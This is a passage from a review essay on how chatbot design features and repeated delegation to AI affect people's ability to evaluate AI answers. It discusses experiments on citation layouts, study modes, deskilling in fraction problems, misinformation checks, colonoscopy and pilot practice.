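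The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's suggestion on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38% switched if the AI had always given advice and 53% if it had sometimes declined to. Among everyone else, the rates were 73% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have found the AI less tiring when it gave advice less often.

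This experiment measured whether participants accepted the AI's advice. It can't measure whether they could tell right advice from wrong, because the advice was never wrong. Each problem had two equally good options, and the AI sometimes recommended switching from one to the other, so accepting its advice did not always improve the decision. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that the experts accepted more advice when it would help them.

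The AI also declined at random. A chatbot that declined when it was unsure would change which answers people see. Suppose it would get 90 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines the 10 it is least sure of, 5 of which it would have got wrong. It then gets 85 of the remaining 90 right, or 94%. A user who accepts every answer now adopts five wrong answers instead of ten because the chatbot's answers are more accurate, but she is no better at evaluating them. She also still has to settle the ten declined questions.

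That may be a good outcome anyway. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people almost stopped saying "I don't know" when AI advice was available. An AI that says it doesn't know would at least leave the question open. The most useful reply to the tenant might be that the answer depends on where she lives.

### Putting the evidence next to the claim

Other designers have tried to make sources easier to use. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four ways of showing a chatbot's sources: in a list that people had to open, on a card that appeared when they hovered over a citation, at the end of each reply, and in a sidebar level with the sentence they supported. Each of the 372 participants used one of these to research a short essay on a political question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care.

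When the chatbot gave few citations, essays by sidebar users scored lower for critical thinking than essays by list users, but they scored higher when it gave many. Based on the published estimates, the effect reversed at very roughly 20 citations per conversation, a little below the average of 26. The sidebar may take up attention when there is little to keep track of and save effort when there is a lot.

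People found the sidebar less useful than the list when there were few citations. None of the four layouts changed how much they trusted the chatbot, and they opened fewer than one source per exchange on average with each. They spent the longest reading sources with the list that hid them, perhaps because those who opened it were already interested.

An AI model scored the essays, and the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's replies. A well-argued essay can still repeat a false claim, so a higher score doesn't show that people became better at rejecting wrong answers.

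PaperTrail splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in a set of scientific papers. Users can see which claims the papers support, which have no support, and what the answer left out. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA researchers. Each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers.

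| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to AI draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered trust, but the researchers using it kept about as much of the AI's text as before. More than half mentioned a lack of time. They had about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One said the time limit had made them depend on the AI more and spend less time checking it.

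People became more doubtful but did nothing about it, which is the opposite of what a designer would want from a warning. But the amount of editing is a poor measure of evaluation, since a careful check may find nothing to change. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure discrimination, which here would mean correcting the unsupported claims and keeping the supported ones.

PaperTrail also relies on AI to find the claims. In a test on biomedical abstracts, it found 88% of the claims that human readers had marked, so its coloured labels can miss claims too.

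### Would people choose a slower chatbot?

One objection to these designs is that people dislike friction, so a company that slowed down its chatbot could lose users to a competitor even if its users made better decisions. User ratings give this objection some support. PaperTrail's users found it harder to use, and some of Chen and Gero's participants found several of the versions frustrating. In the experiment with meals, people tended to do best in cases where the AI was wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least.

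But people dislike some kinds of friction more than others. Ghosh and colleagues' questions about assumptions did not make the work feel harder. In the meal experiment, people rated their wish to use the forcing designs often at 3.62 out of 5, close to the 3.78 for ordinary explanations and well above the 3.13 for working without AI. The tasks were short and set by researchers, so the results are weak evidence of which chatbot people would keep using at home.

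Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision a lot. One way is to interrupt people when the model is unsure. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and its 20 least confident answers in every 100 contain half of its errors. If it interrupts people on only those 20 answers instead of all 100, the share of interruptions that concern a mistake rises from one in ten to one in four, and people are far more likely to find the interruptions worthwhile.

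The other five errors would then reach the user without an interruption, and she might take that as a sign that the answer was safe. Neither these interruptions nor wording that reflects the model's confidence would alert her to an error the model made with high confidence.

It seems better to interrupt people when the stakes are high. A chatbot can detect that a question is about the law, a medicine or a large sum of money even if it can't detect that its answer is wrong. Few people would mind waiting an extra minute before sending a legal demand, and they could still get a recipe immediately. The interruption would have to lead to a useful check. A link to the official rule for her area would help the tenant check the deadline, but making her guess it first would do little because she has no idea what it is.

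### Study modes

Developers have mostly introduced friction as a separate mode for students. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) reported the launch of OpenAI's study mode in July 2025. In this mode, ChatGPT works through a problem step by step and asks questions suited to the student's level instead of just giving an answer. It follows special instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other specialists. Google offers Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic offers a learning mode in Claude.

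OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* said the company planned to train this behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. Students who just want the answer can still use the ordinary chatbot, and Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) notes that even the team behind ChatGPT admits it can be used as an "answer machine".

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Some had access to one of two versions of study mode. The others used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, in relative terms. In neuroscience, where technical problems cut into their study time, there was no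 clear difference.

The microeconomics result is encouraging, but the comparison was between study mode and no AI. Ordinary ChatGPT might have raised scores just as much, so the result doesn't show that the guiding questions helped. To test that, OpenAI would need a third group using the standard chatbot.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial of LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, in which 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools received either prewritten hints or one-to-one tutoring by chat. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM supervised by a person. Because a trained adult was there to catch the model's mistakes, the trial is a poor test of whether students would catch them alone.

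*Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. It also notes that students can get round such limits when an unrestricted chatbot is available.

An exam score measures what students learned, not whether they would reject a wrong answer from the chatbot. Developers could test whether they would by planting occasional mistakes in both study mode and the standard version, with the students' consent, and comparing how many students notice them in each. They would also have to count how often students challenge correct answers.

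## What repeated delegation does to the ability to judge answers

Students can notice a planted mistake only if they have the skill to recognise it, and the same is true of anyone reading a chatbot's explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, readers could catch the contradiction in the confidently worded explanation about Brazil only if they could estimate a share from two population figures. If people get worse at tasks like this because chatbots do them instead, they will find the same explanations harder to check.

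*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as losing a skill through disuse, and notes that each act of delegation that leads to it may be reasonable. People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place, as the tenant did with deposit law. Both differ from making less effort, which a person can reverse as soon as she has a reason to.

### Ten minutes with an assistant

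Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the US. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Half or slightly more of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used the same approach with reading comprehension. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

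| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. That removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because a weak student could copy three answers from the assistant. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a pretest that everyone took without AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

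Part of the gap is probably due to reduced effort. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and skipped problems counted as wrong. If people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain about half of the gap in each experiment.

Another part of the difference may come from the comparison group's extra practice rather than a loss of skill in the AI group. People without AI had just worked through a dozen similar problems and had seen the solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three fraction problems in the final test was identical to one they had already done. Missing practice still matters, especially for a student, but ten minutes of it is easy to make up.

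Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* reports that the team presented the study at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, and quotes Liu on "desirable difficulties", the struggle that builds skill over time.

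#### Answers or hints

In the second experiment, the researchers asked people with AI how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, without AI | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI, and those who asked for answers did clearly worse. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences in scores may not be due to how they used it. Those who ignored the AI (third row) scored 12 points higher than the comparison group, although neither group had used AI. They must have been keener or better at fractions, even though the pretest showed no significant difference between the groups. The same could be true of people who asked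 for hints.

A school trial is better evidence that the kind of help matters. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes how Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with access did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Liu and colleagues add that a version designed to guide students instead of answering for them partly prevented the harm.

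All of these experiments tested whether people could solve problems, which is a different task from evaluating an answer. The two tasks are close for fractions, since anyone who can work out the sum can check it. The reading questions are perhaps closer to what the tenant would have to do. Participants had to work out how the writer of one text would respond to the argument in another, and the tenant would have to compare the chatbot's claim with the wording of a statute.

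### A month of checking news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how well 67 people judged news headlines over four weeks. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged some new items alone.

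The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items it discussed. When people judged new items without help immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. MIT News describes this as people getting worse at detecting misinformation on their own.

That is stronger than the results support. The study also measured how well people did at the start of each session, before they had talked to the chatbot that day, which is the better measure of lasting skill. This score fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the margin of error ran from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. The result suggests that people learned little or nothing from a month of conversations, and it leaves open whether they lost any skill.

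Rani and colleagues attribute the larger drop at least partly to short-term dependence or tiredness after using the AI. They had no comparison group that did the same sessions without a chatbot, so boredom by the third session or harder later items might also explain the drop.

The drop is still worrying because it came mostly from people accepting more fake news, not from becoming more doubtful in general. On the researchers' trend lines, accuracy just after using the chatbot fell over the month by about 26 points for fake items and 3 points for real ones, so discrimination between real and fake news fell by about 29 points.

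The researchers also looked at what the chatbot did in each conversation. When it asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse during the conversation but better alone afterwards. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* therefore recommends systems that ask questions over systems that give answers. The finding fits the results on hints, but the evidence is thin. Rani and colleagues compared 21 kinds of conversational move, so a few would probably show a link by chance. Another kind of question, asking people how confident they were, was associated with much worse judgement afterwards.

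The sorting of participants into types, including the "Dependency Developers", deserves even less weight, because the paper uses one participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" to illustrate both people who became dependent and people who became more sceptical.

### Checking work that one has delegated

Delegating a piece of work may also make a person worse at judging that work, even if their general ability does not decline. In the programming experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants found 88.5% of the planted errors in code they had written, 80.0% in code they had produced with a chatbot and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After statistical adjustment, they took about 33 seconds to find each error in their own code, 42 in the chatbot-assisted code and 87 in the unfamiliar code.

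People who produced code with a chatbot learned a good deal about that code, though less than people who wrote it themselves. Those who copied more of the chatbot's code and pasted in more of the task description took longer to find errors. The chatbot saved people ten minutes on average, but screen recordings gave no clear sign that they spent any of that time on extra testing. One participant described treating the generated code as finished once the tests passed.

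Writing the code themselves gave participants an advantage partly because they remembered the original. They said they found 59% of the errors in their own code this way, compared with 34% in the chatbot-assisted code. They could do this because the researchers added the errors after the code had passed its tests. When a chatbot makes a mistake in its first reply, the user has no correct version to remember.

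Oertel and colleagues describe other studies with similar results. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI did worse on a later quiz, especially if they let the AI write the code. Balepur and colleagues found that students who built a website with a coding agent, which does more of the work itself, understood the site much less well than students who used a chatbot.

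None of this shows that anyone became a worse programmer, because Oertel and colleagues compared the same people on different pieces of code and didn't measure their general ability before and after. If the tenant lets a chatbot write her letter, she may be slower to notice when her landlord's reply misrepresents it, but she won't necessarily be worse at reading the next statute.

### Surveys and colonoscopies

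Two of the most widely cited sources on this question provide only weak evidence. Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) linked heavier use of AI tools with weaker critical thinking, but people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were also more likely to follow wrong answers after only a few minutes with a chatbot.

In the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey, knowledge workers reported putting less effort into thinking when they used AI. Such reports can be inaccurate, and even accurate ones describe effort rather than ability. Someone who puts less thought into routine emails when using AI may still be able to write one without it.

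In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured doctors' performance at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The centres used it only on some days. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

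The study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors this experienced could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. The patients also differed between the periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain.

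In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. Neither group's before-and-after difference was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

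The trial could have missed a modest effect, since three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. But Pedersen and colleagues suggest a plausible way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured them, so their decline may go away once they stop using it. The news study had a similar pattern, with a large drop just after people used the chatbot and a smaller, uncertain one by the start of the next session.

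### Less effort or less ability?

People often choose to check less, but they may also stop without noticing. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system. One described examining the agent's work at first and then relaxing: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This person could presumably start checking again. Another said that when busy, they might not notice that they had stopped checking.

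People who don't check answers can also lose the ability to check them over time, because they get no practice. Pilots have relied on automation for longer than people have relied on chatbots. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they landed by hand than total flying experience. In another study, pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to control the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. These studies make it plausible that years of delegation cause a lasting loss of ability, but they can't show how quickly this would happen to someone who asks a chatbot about the law.

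*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish lost ability from reduced effort. Researchers would randomly vary how much people gain from checking answers, test their ability when they have a good reason to try, and repeat the test over time. If performance recovers as soon as people are motivated, they had only been making less effort.

To test whether repeated delegation makes people worse at judging a chatbot's explanations, researchers could ask some people to delegate their questions to a chatbot for several months and others to work out their own answers. Everyone would then judge the same mix of right and wrong answers, with explanations, and earn money for correct judgments. Some would take the test the next day and others after a month without AI. None of the studies above did this, so the evidence for such an effect is still indirect.

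### Skills that people can afford to lose

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that losing a skill through delegation can be harmless when the tool is reliable and the skill matters only in a few contexts. If the tenant has only one deposit dispute in her life, she loses little by never learning deposit law.

Liu and colleagues reply that some skills that look replaceable are needed to learn others, as fractions are needed for algebra. The skills the tenant would use to check an answer are broadly of this kind. She has to notice that the rule depends on where she lives, find the official text and read it closely. She'll need these skills again for employment contracts and insurance claims, whether or not she remembers the rules on deposits.

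How much skill a person needs to judge an answer also depends on what comes with it. Someone who could never solve a large maze can still see that a proposed route crosses a wall. But most everyday answers don't come with support that is so easy to check. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes that novices may lack the knowledge to supervise AI in a field, and that even experts may miss subtle errors. In one of its tasks, no participant caught a mistake that they could have found only by checking the output's claims against the evidence.

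Delegation can also build the ability to judge answers. The tenant, for example, had never heard of the rule on wear and tear before she asked, and she now knows enough to look it up. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* suggests that reviewing AI output may develop skill at supervising it. Some designs meant to protect skill, such as feedback on how people use an assistant, had modest success.

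Gan and Gan make the best argument for worrying about skills that seem unnecessary. They model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Let *m* be the chance of missing an error while the checker works, *K* the staff's own skill and *G* the precision of the checker. Their main condition is

∂²*m* / ∂*K*∂*G* > 0

Extra skill prevents fewer errors when the checker is better. Practice takes time, so an organisation with a better checker will sensibly give staff less of it. In one numerical example, staff with the best checker catch 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for staff with the weakest. When the checker first fails, staff who had the best one catch 21.5% of errors, while staff who had the weakest catch 75.0%.

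The numbers are illustrative, and the gap narrows to 6 points within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once. The managers in the model foresee the loss and accept it, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or naive. The argument also applies to individuals. As chatbots improve, checking their answers catches an error less often, so people have less reason to stay good at checking, and the errors that remain will probably be harder to spot.

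Some professions deal with this by requiring practice. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The tenant could do something similar by properly checking one chatbot answer in ten, including some she has no reason to doubt. This would take a little time, but it would keep her in practice and she would learn how often the chatbot is right.
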